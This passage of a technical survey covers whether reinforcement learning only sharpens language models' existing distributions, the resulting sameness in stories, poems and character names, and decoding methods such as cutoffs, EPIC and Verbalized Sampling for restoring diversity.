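Milder sharpening came closer to matching task reward. When the training target was the starting model's distribution raised to a power of 1.25, with no reward for correctness, Qwen3 4B scored 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT. Its gain was half of the gain from task reward on AIME 2024 and four fifths on HMMT, but only about 15% on AIME 2025. These tests are small (AIME has 30 problems a year), so the fractions are imprecise. Powers of 2 and 4 left the model below its starting accuracy on all three tests.

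The comparison may also be unfair to power sampling. At a power of 1, the sampler should behave exactly like the starting model, but it scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, while the starting model scored 29.5%. Something in the implementation or settings evidently lowered its accuracy.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same weakness on hard problems with a different setup. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently beat ordinary sampling on these problems, and it roughly doubled the share of answers that never reached a conclusion or ended in repetition. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18–27% of the gain from training, across three models. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues measured gains from a baseline with a temperature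 of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution somewhat.

They then let the base model write the answers but took the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, much as in Meng and colleagues' experiments. To see where the gain came from, they tried simpler changes to the base model:

| Change to the base model | Accuracy on AIME, % |
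|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Begin every answer with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Also take the base model's own first choice where the two models disagree | 14.7 |
| Take the trained model's first choice there instead | 18.4 |

Sharpening the base model's output distribution at these points therefore helped only a little, and most of the benefit came from choosing different tokens. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at fixed cues, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

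Lowering the temperature never changes which next token is most likely, so it cannot explain these different choices. Sharpening whole answers can explain them, as the example with tokens a and b shows. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution also differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain positions. The small number of changed tokens is therefore compatible with either view. The stronger evidence against sharpening is that power sampling failed to reproduce the gain.

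With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the combination of the two 67.5%. The combination's lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not over the base model, and the combination requires running both models for every token. The result suggests that the trained model's decisions can help with problems it rarely solves on its own because it has lost some of the base model's variety.

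### Objections to pass@k

A crossover at large k is weaker evidence if the base model's extra successes are lucky guesses. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as attempts increase, provided the chance of a correct answer is above zero. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even uniform guessing would find the answer to 23% of the problems in 256 attempts. A model that narrowed the options to 100 and guessed among them would find the answer to 92%.

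*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a language-model judge also approves the reasoning. Manual inspection had shown that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model scored well on CoT-Pass@K even when several judgements all had to approve the reasoning, but on Minerva it scored no better than the base model.

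The judge used for the score proved unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) corrupted the reasoning in solutions and found that judges still approved them at almost the same rate. The judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, and the one originally used for the score also approved most wrong answers.

Manual checks partly support the original result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. They also found at least one for five of six hard AIME problems. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise found valid reasoning behind most correct answers in a random sample. Guessing also cannot explain the crossovers in code and formal proof, where a lucky final answer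 is not enough.

The crossover does not always occur. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found one on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested. The paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

### Longer training and problems at the edge of ability

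Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model. In their tests, sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k only slightly.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence for both views. On 29 school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and correct afterward. The base model could already solve each of the 29 within 64 attempts. In a longer run, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answer format was graded leniently. The paper presents this as a modest gain in reasoning, but sharpening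 could also raise single-attempt accuracy.

A model learns almost nothing from training on problems far too hard for it. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct one, and the rest produce no update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses large samples to find problems just beyond the model's reach, then adds a little guidance from a teacher model until some attempts succeed. This method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary RLVR. The improvement is partly distillation, since the teacher supplies information that the base model may lack.

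In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This could explain much of the disagreement, because studies that find only sharpening tend to use standard mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily.

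### Combining skills

A model might be able to do each step of a solution and still fail to combine them. Studying whether reinforcement learning can teach it to do so can help test whether the gains are only sharpening, since the combination may be new even when none of the steps are.

The results so far depend on the training data. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but seldom solved problems that required two together. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each part needs the previous answer. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve the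 individual parts.

Training directly on combined problems works better than training on single ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined together and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems, and one with 30 billion reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

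Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that split the work evenly before those with long chains of dependent steps, some of which remained difficult. These results are better evidence of generalisation than a rise in pass@k on familiar problems, though they come from a single puzzle.

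### Open problems solved by frontier models

Most of these experiments use models with at most 32 billion parameters and problems whose answers people already know. By late 2026, much stronger systems had solved major open problems. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. Whatever reinforcement learning contributes, these systems can do more than repeat known solutions.

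Such results do not show which mechanism is responsible, because sharpening can also produce solutions that no one has seen before. Suppose a proof depends on 50 independent decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, so it finds the whole proof about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If training raised the chance of each correct decision to 95%, the model would succeed in about 8% of attempts. This would look like a new ability in any practical pass@k test, even though the base model could already produce each step easily.

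To tell the explanations apart, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, and then check how probable the decisive steps were before training. Matrenok and colleagues caution that broader coverage does not prove that a model has found new strategies, so even a large gain on that test would not be conclusive.

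## Sameness in stories, poems and other open-ended text

A request for a story, a motto or a metaphor has many good answers, so agreement between repeated attempts means lost variety, whereas on a mathematics problem it is usually a good sign. A single model can repeat itself, and models from different developers can give similar answers. Sharpening leads directly to repetition within a model, but it makes different models more alike only if they already favour the same answers.

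Suppose each answer to a prompt expresses one idea, and two models choose idea $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$. Two answers from the first model share an idea with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, and an answer from the first model shares an idea with an answer from the second with probability $\sum_i p_iq_i$. The table starts from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three ideas, then squares them and rescales them to sum to 1 for both models.

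| | Same model twice | Two models, same ranking | Two models, opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Squared and rescaled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

When two models rank possible outputs in opposite orders, sharpening makes their text less alike, because each model puts more probability on the outputs it already ranks highest. If models from many companies converge on one idea, sharpening may have strengthened the agreement, but the agreement must have come from something the models share, such as training text.

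### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of both kinds of sameness. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots, a dataset they called Infinity-Chat. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of the queries and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1, and the researchers measured how similar the answers' embeddings were.

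Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the highest was between a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba model. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good but different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but they caution in the current version of their paper that this is a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison using the original answers of 43 of the models. They looked at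 pairs of answers that took different ideas from the same prompt, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. So some convergence remains, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same question in the same language and tone. Similarity in the stricter comparison may also partly reflect a writing style common to all the models, and only a matched set of human answers could show whether it does.

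Another of the original measurements was the number of models that contributed to the 50 most similar answers to a query. The average was about eight out of 25. The number would be one if different models' answers never overlapped. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Nobody has made the same measurement for 25 independent human writers.

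### Metaphors for time

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label the metaphors for time in each answer. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. Many answers listed several metaphors, which inflates the count of rarer images. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The plot's second cluster is therefore misleading, but correcting it makes the answers look more concentrated on one image.

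Time is also a favourable example for the hivemind claim, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models could be exaggerating a human habit or merely reproducing it. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. For stories, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weijia Xu and colleagues, which estimated that human writing had seven to nine times the plot diversity of model writing.

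Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or training on other models' output, could explain why models from different companies agree, but they tested neither cause. Fortier and colleagues' model favoured the river even though its fine-tuning data contained no example of it, which suggests that the preference came from pretraining text. Developers draw that text from much the same sources.

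### How reward models score answers people like equally

Post-training would add to the problem if reward models gave different scores to answers that people like equally well. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, from 25 people per item. Some people scored single answers from 1 to 5, and others compared two answers to the same query. The researchers then correlated the human judgements with scores from six leading reward models, four language-model judges and the perplexities of 56 language models.

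The correlations were much lower for answers that people rated about equally good and for answers on which raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training with such scores overvalues one answer among several that people like equally. If the KL penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward could make the model favor one of them.

But a correlation also falls when researchers keep only items of similar quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. In a subset where quality varies only half as much, it is 0.45, although the reward model is just as accurate. A more direct test would measure the size of the reward gaps between equally liked answers. The study also did not train a policy on these rewards, so it does not show how much variety training on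 them would remove.

### A million poems

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, October 2026) is the largest study of a single genre. Sixteen instruction-tuned open models wrote 1.13 million poems in 15 forms, such as the haiku and the sonnet, on 248 topics. Nineteen models wrote the requests, about 70,000 of them, to keep any one wording from shaping the results.

The researchers first measured how many words two poems of the same form and topic share. They divided the number of content words that occur in both poems by the number that occur in either, so two poems with 20 distinct content words each and five in common would score 5/35, or 0.14. Model averages ranged from 0.096 for the larger Olmo model to 0.148 for two small Qwen models. For every model, pairs of its own poems scored higher on average than pairs of poems by randomly chosen models.

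Common words and phrases are also partly shared across models and partly specific to one model family. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But "plea" appeared in 26–53% of poems by the Gemma models and in no more than 2% of those by any other model. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". These differences would be much smaller if all the models had collapsed onto the same style.

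The models also used many rare words and rhymes, which a reader of a few poems would never notice. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31–50% of all rhymes, and the most common 1% of content words made up 46–62% of all content words used. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness, meaning that the models usually use a much narrower vocabulary than they can. Some of the rare words are mistakes, such as "unrelentless".

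In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the corresponding shares were 12% and 25%. The researchers caution that this collection is far smaller than the models' sets of poems and has a different mix of forms and topics. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger sample keeps adding rare words to the vocabulary. If a vocabulary grows from 10,000 words to 30,000, its top 1% grows from 100 words to 300 and covers more of the text. The comparison therefore overstates the gap between models and poets by an unknown amount. Samples of equal size would have avoided this problem.

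A sharpened distribution would produce this pattern of a few dominant choices and many rare ones. But the study did not include base models or record token probabilities, so it cannot show how much of the concentration came from post-training.

### Character names

Names are easier to count than ideas, and a writer usually has hundreds of equally good ones to choose from. In November 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues published an analysis of 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. They used 20 models, counting versions with image input or a reasoning mode separately. Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ named characters, that chance is

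$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The average was 7.3%, the same as if a model chose evenly among about 14 names. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Real-world popularity does not explain such rates. Leo is the most common name in both the French birth register and the French stories, but it accounts for 0.7% of births and 16.6% of characters.

Some name preferences were again specific to particular models. Gemini Flash Lite's most common name was Elias in every language, while Gemma 3 27B favoured Tiber in English. Languages also shared few overused names, so a list made for English would miss many of those in Spanish or German.

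The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most common names. This reduced repetition, but other names became common instead. Collisions between names that had not been common before rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%, and Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. Many of the replacements were invented. The share of English names that appear in US birth records fell from 52% to 20%, and the share of German names in a Berlin register fell from 43% to 9%. We would expect this if the models' probabilities are concentrated at every level of the list, so that removing the top names exposes the next most likely ones.

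A different procedure nearly eliminated the repetition. The model wrote the story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. Choosing a set at random according to these probabilities reduced collisions by 89%. Adding a program that counted the names already used brought the reduction to 95%, leaving a collision rate of 0.4%. In a small blind test, three readers, one of them the first author, showed no significant preference between these stories and the ordinary ones.

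The models could therefore produce many suitable names, but ordinary sampling rarely produced them. The models also write each story without any record of earlier ones, so even a mild preference for Elara leads to many repeats over thousands of stories. More varied names did not make the plots more varied, and the researchers do not claim that they did.

### Base models against aligned models

None of these studies compares models before and after post-training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, ICLR 2024) is an early comparison between stages. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that RLHF made the summaries less diverse than SFT did, both in wording and in embedding distance.

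West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's instruction-tuned version and with three stages of Tulu 3, which starts from the same base. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the base model gave answers much closer to a uniform distribution. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which was already the base model's most common answer. This bias persisted when they adjusted the temperature to account for the difference in entropy, so lower entropy cannot fully explain it.

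When asked for ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models made the opposite mistake and produced sequences that were more varied than chance. They mostly avoided repeating any number, whereas only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random ones do.

West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players lose. In hide and seek, the model picks one of seven hiding places, and the opponent, a program that can read the model's probabilities, searches the most likely one. In rock paper scissors, the program plays the move that beats the model's most likely choice. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate for the 70-billion-parameter models, in percentage points.

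| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Here the program's success rate is directly linked to sharpening because it is the average probability of the model's most likely choice. In hide and seek, this rate was 69% for Meta's version and 24.5% for the base model. Within the Tulu sequence, SFT caused the largest loss in hide and seek and DPO caused the largest in rock paper scissors, while reinforcement learning added little to the loss in either game.

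The researchers then had the base model and two tuned ones each write five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, and raters compared the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most preferred poem on one and the most pleasant poem on none. Across the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If preference data show the same pattern, training on them would favour pleasant poems over original ones, much as typicality bias favours familiar text.

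The contest was small, and picking a single winner favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality. The base model's poems had the worst median preference rank of the three models, 10.5 out of 15. The base model might therefore suit someone who can read 20 drafts and keep one, but probably not someone who needs the first draft to be usable.

### Randomness without differing views

People's answers vary in a more structured way than a random generator's. One person may consistently link "optimism" with yellow and another with blue. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether simulated groups reproduce this structure. They asked each simulated person twice for the colour that best matches each of 199 words, then compared the variation between people with the variation within one person's answers. Human participants scored 15.8 on their measure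 of the difference between these two kinds of variation.

No model reached the human score. In five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the model with further preference training usually scored the same as its counterpart or lower. Gemma was an exception at a higher temperature. Most of the comparison models were already instruction-tuned, so this result mainly concerns the effect of adding preference training after instruction tuning.

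Murthy and colleagues tried to create different simulated people by raising the temperature as high as 2 and by adding text to the prompt. Changing the prompt had about three times the effect of changing the temperature. Adding unrelated or scrambled sentences worked better than adding descriptions of a person's age, home town and job.

In a second task, the models simulated people judging which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but they rarely fell into distinct groups with different ideas of, for example, a politician. Raising entropy can add random disagreement of this kind without adding a new point of view.

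### More good answers, but less variety among them

Shypula and colleagues measured "effective semantic diversity", which counts differences only among outputs of sufficient quality. They tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at different stages of post-training, on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program was valid if it ran without errors on a set of test inputs, and two programs counted as different if they gave different results.

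Measures that ignored quality often showed less diversity after preference training. But in both code and stories, the preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT and base models on effective diversity, which counts only outputs that are good enough. Both results can hold if, for example, a base model and a tuned model each write 100 programs, and 20 of the base model's programs work, 18 of them different, while 80 of the tuned model's work, 40 of them different. The tuned model's working programs are more repetitive, but the user gets more than twice as many different ones.

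When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, they also found less variety after preference training, but the rise in quality outweighed this loss on their measure. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, stories from Olmo 3 also improved while becoming more alike.

How far quality outweighs variety depends on the formula. For stories, each pair of outputs scores

$$V_1V_2\,(1-\text{similarity})$$

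where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are quality ratings between 0 and 1 from a language-model judge. If average quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the product of the two ratings quadruples, so a model could lose half its variety and still double its score. The pairwise formula for programs has another weakness, because it treats a working program and a failing one as different. A model that writes the same working program half the time and fails otherwise scores 0.5, the same as a model that chooses evenly between two working programs.

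### The effect of the prompt

A model's score for sameness also depends on what the user asks for. In the poetry study, average scores for the 15 forms ranged from 0.082 for couplets to 0.159 for haiku, a wider range than between models. Differences in length may explain part of this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues required each story to include five given items in order. They report that stories written without this requirement were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.312 instead of 0.271. They also cite earlier research in which originality varied more with the prompt than with the model.

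Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. All five increased embedding diversity. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from unusual wording or obscure images.

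### People who write with models

When people write with the help of models, the texts they publish under their own names can become more alike. Doshi and Hauser described the problem in the title of a 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it a social dilemma, because each writer benefits while the overall range of writing shrinks. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which groups that used a language model came up with more similar ideas.

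The largest study of such effects, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), covers more than 880,000 texts. Its first part tracks how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts from 2018 onwards. This variance declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

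Other changes over the same years could have contributed, and the variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. The estimated share of AI-written text helped predict later declines in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news. The prediction for stories relied on 20 months of past values in a series of only 83 months, which leaves little data for testing it.

In the second part, a controlled experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report statistically significant reductions in variance of 21–50% across datasets and models. They give 12 comparisons covering two of the instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar. Variance fell in 11 of these, significantly in ten, but rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. These models are now old,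 and newer ones may edit differently.

The rewritten texts kept nearly all of their original meaning, according to embedding similarity, so this experiment shows a narrowing of style rather than ideas. Classifiers that predicted writers' traits, such as age, personality or political party, were less accurate on the rewritten texts, losing about six points of F1 (which combines precision and recall) on average. Their errors skewed towards labelling writers as older people, men or Democrats. Nature Asia (2026) notes that this could make language-based assessments less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment.

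Low entropy is only a small part of the explanation here. Suppose a model moves the complexity $c$ of each text a fraction $s$ of the way towards its own usual level, and that randomness in its wording adds variance $\sigma^2$. The variance across the rewritten texts is then

$$(1-s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c)+\sigma^2$$

If $\sigma^2$ is negligible, moving each text 11% of the way toward the editor's usual style reduces the variance by 21%, and moving it 29% of the way halves it. Low entropy contributes only by keeping $\sigma^2$ small. Most of the lost variance would come from many people sending their drafts to an editor with the same usual style, and a less predictable editor would only add noise back.

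*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) raises the broader concern that language models could influence what people argue as well as how they phrase it, because they take part in writing and reasoning, while earlier tools mostly stored or retrieved information. The type of model probably matters too. Padmakumar and He (2023), as cited by Shypula and colleagues, found that essays written with help from an RLHF-trained model were less diverse than those written with help from a base model.

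## Restoring diversity when text is generated

Users can make a model's output more varied without retraining it by changing the sampling method, the prompt, or the model that generates each word. Raising the temperature, the most obvious remedy, works poorly on a sharpened model. Asking for several answers at once usually works better and requires no special access.

### Temperature and cutoffs

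A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens more probability, including the wrong ones. Sampling programs therefore often discard part of the list before they draw a token, and rescale what is left. Three rules are common:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability.

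The table shows how many of five tokens each rule keeps.

| Next-token probabilities | Top-k, $k=2$ | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Min-p, fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.20 for each token | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Unlike top-k, top-p and min-p adapt to the model's uncertainty. All three cutoffs only remove options, so none of them adds variety by itself, but they can make a higher temperature safer. Cao and colleagues describe such cutoffs as the standard remedy for text that drifts into incoherence, and note that they improve the text but raise log loss.

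To see why raising the temperature alone fails to restore diversity, suppose a sharpened model gives one good token a probability of 99% and nine other good tokens 0.1% each, while 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

| Temperature | Favourite idea, % | Nine other good ideas, % | Nonsense, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 95.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
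| 2 | 22.4 | 6.4 | 71.2 |

The nine good ideas never get much more than 7% of the probability, because the nonsense far outnumbers them. Top-k with $k=10$ solves the problem in this example. At a temperature of 2, it leaves the favourite with 78% and the other nine ideas with 22% between them. But it works only because the ten good ideas rank in the top ten and the user knows there are ten.

### Where the valid tokens are

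In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (May 2026), Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested both conditions. They call a model order calibrated if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, and shape calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid texts that begin with it. They give an example of poor shape calibration in which GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

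Researchers tested the token ranking by forcing a model to continue with each candidate token in turn, then letting it finish by always choosing its most likely next token. A language-model judge scored the results. For a story that began with "In", the 201st-ranked token of Qwen3.5-35B led to a good story set in "Obsidian City". The 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story", and the 42,273rd led to another good story, which began "In cartoons". A cutoff low enough to keep the 42,273rd token would also keep many tokens that lead to nonsense.

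The researchers measured this trade-off by precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. Even the best possible cutoff had to give up some of one for the other, and the trade-off worsened over three successive tokens. Larger models did only slightly better. Losses in recall also compound, because the recall of a whole text is the product of the recalls at each step. If every cutoff keeps 80% of the valid continuations, only about 11% of the valid texts remain reachable after ten steps.

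The judge agreed with human labels in only 81% of cases. Mistaken labels would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model had ranked them perfectly, so the study probably overstates how much the model mixes them.

The shape of the distribution can reduce diversity even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose two tokens are valid and each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by a constant factor. Lowering the temperature until the third token's probability is close to zero also brings the second's close to zero, so the model almost always picks the first. For distributions of this form, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if temperature is the only control, making nearly all outputs valid cuts diversity by about half or more at every position with more than one valid token. After ten such positions, at most about 0.1% of the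 possible diversity remains.

They then compared the usual cutoffs with an oracle that kept only tokens the judge had labelled valid. The oracle acted on two tokens per text. For the other methods, the table gives the most diverse setting with at least 80% validity.

| Method | Embedding distance | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
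| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The scores vary widely (the embedding distances have a spread of 0.11 to 0.15), so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The oracle's lead still suggests that the model can continue sensibly from many tokens that cutoffs remove.

The result was more hopeful on a simpler task, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random US state. A cutoff set using only the number of valid tokens, not their identities, reached perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked every valid token above the invalid ones, so the ordinary rules failed only because they put the cutoff in the wrong place.

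### Entropy-aligned decoding

Cutoffs judge a token by its own probability and ignore what follows it. EPIC, the method that Ahmed and Singh published in January 2026, also considers how uncertain the next few tokens would be. It draws token $y_t$ from

$$p_\alpha(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,e^{-\alpha H_k(y_t)}$$

where $H_k(y_t)$ is the entropy of the $k$ tokens after $y_t$. A positive $\alpha$ favours tokens with predictable continuations, and a negative $\alpha$ favours tokens that lead to more varied ones. In the earlier example with "Yes" and "Well", $\alpha=1$ gives the two words weights of 0.4 and 0.6/3, so the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

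EPIC chooses the $\alpha$ that gives the lowest log loss on reference text for the task. Computing $H_k$ for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the program narrows the field first:

1. It adds a particular kind of random noise to each token's log-probability. Picking the highest total is then equivalent to drawing a token at random from the distribution.
2. It drops every token so far behind the leader that no possible entropy term could close the gap. If only one token is left, that token wins.
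3. Otherwise, it computes the entropy one step ahead for the remaining tokens and ranks them by the best score each could still reach.
4. It samples short continuations of the top candidates to estimate $H_k$, and stops when one candidate's score beats the best that any other could reach.

Ahmed and Singh expect this to take about four entropy estimates per token with the largest $\alpha$ in their experiments. They looked four tokens ahead. For the table, GPT-5 judged stories and news summaries against versions generated with min-p.

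| Method | Stories, win rate % | Summaries, win rate % | School mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 0 | 2 | not given |
| Top-k, $k=50$ | 54 | 49 | 72.0 |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | 51 | 52 | 74.4 |
| Min-p, 0.2 at temperature 1.5 | reference | reference | 75.6 |
| Always the most likely token | not given | not given | 79.3 |
| EPIC | 58 | 56 | 85.4 |

At temperature 1.5 without a cutoff, the text was nearly always gibberish, yet it had the best self-BLEU score. EPIC's stories also shared fewer word sequences with one another than those from the cutoff methods did, but the study did not measure whether their plots differed more. The mathematics scores all fit a test of 82 problems. If that was the test's size, EPIC solved five more problems than always taking the most likely token did.

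With the best $\alpha$, the method provably matches the model's look-ahead entropy to that of real text without raising log loss. But the proof averages over openings taken from real text, so it does not cover the drift that occurs when a model continues its own text.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt. A user might write, "Give me five short stories about a bear and the probability of each. Choose unusual ones, each with a probability under 0.10." The user can then pick one at random or keep them all.

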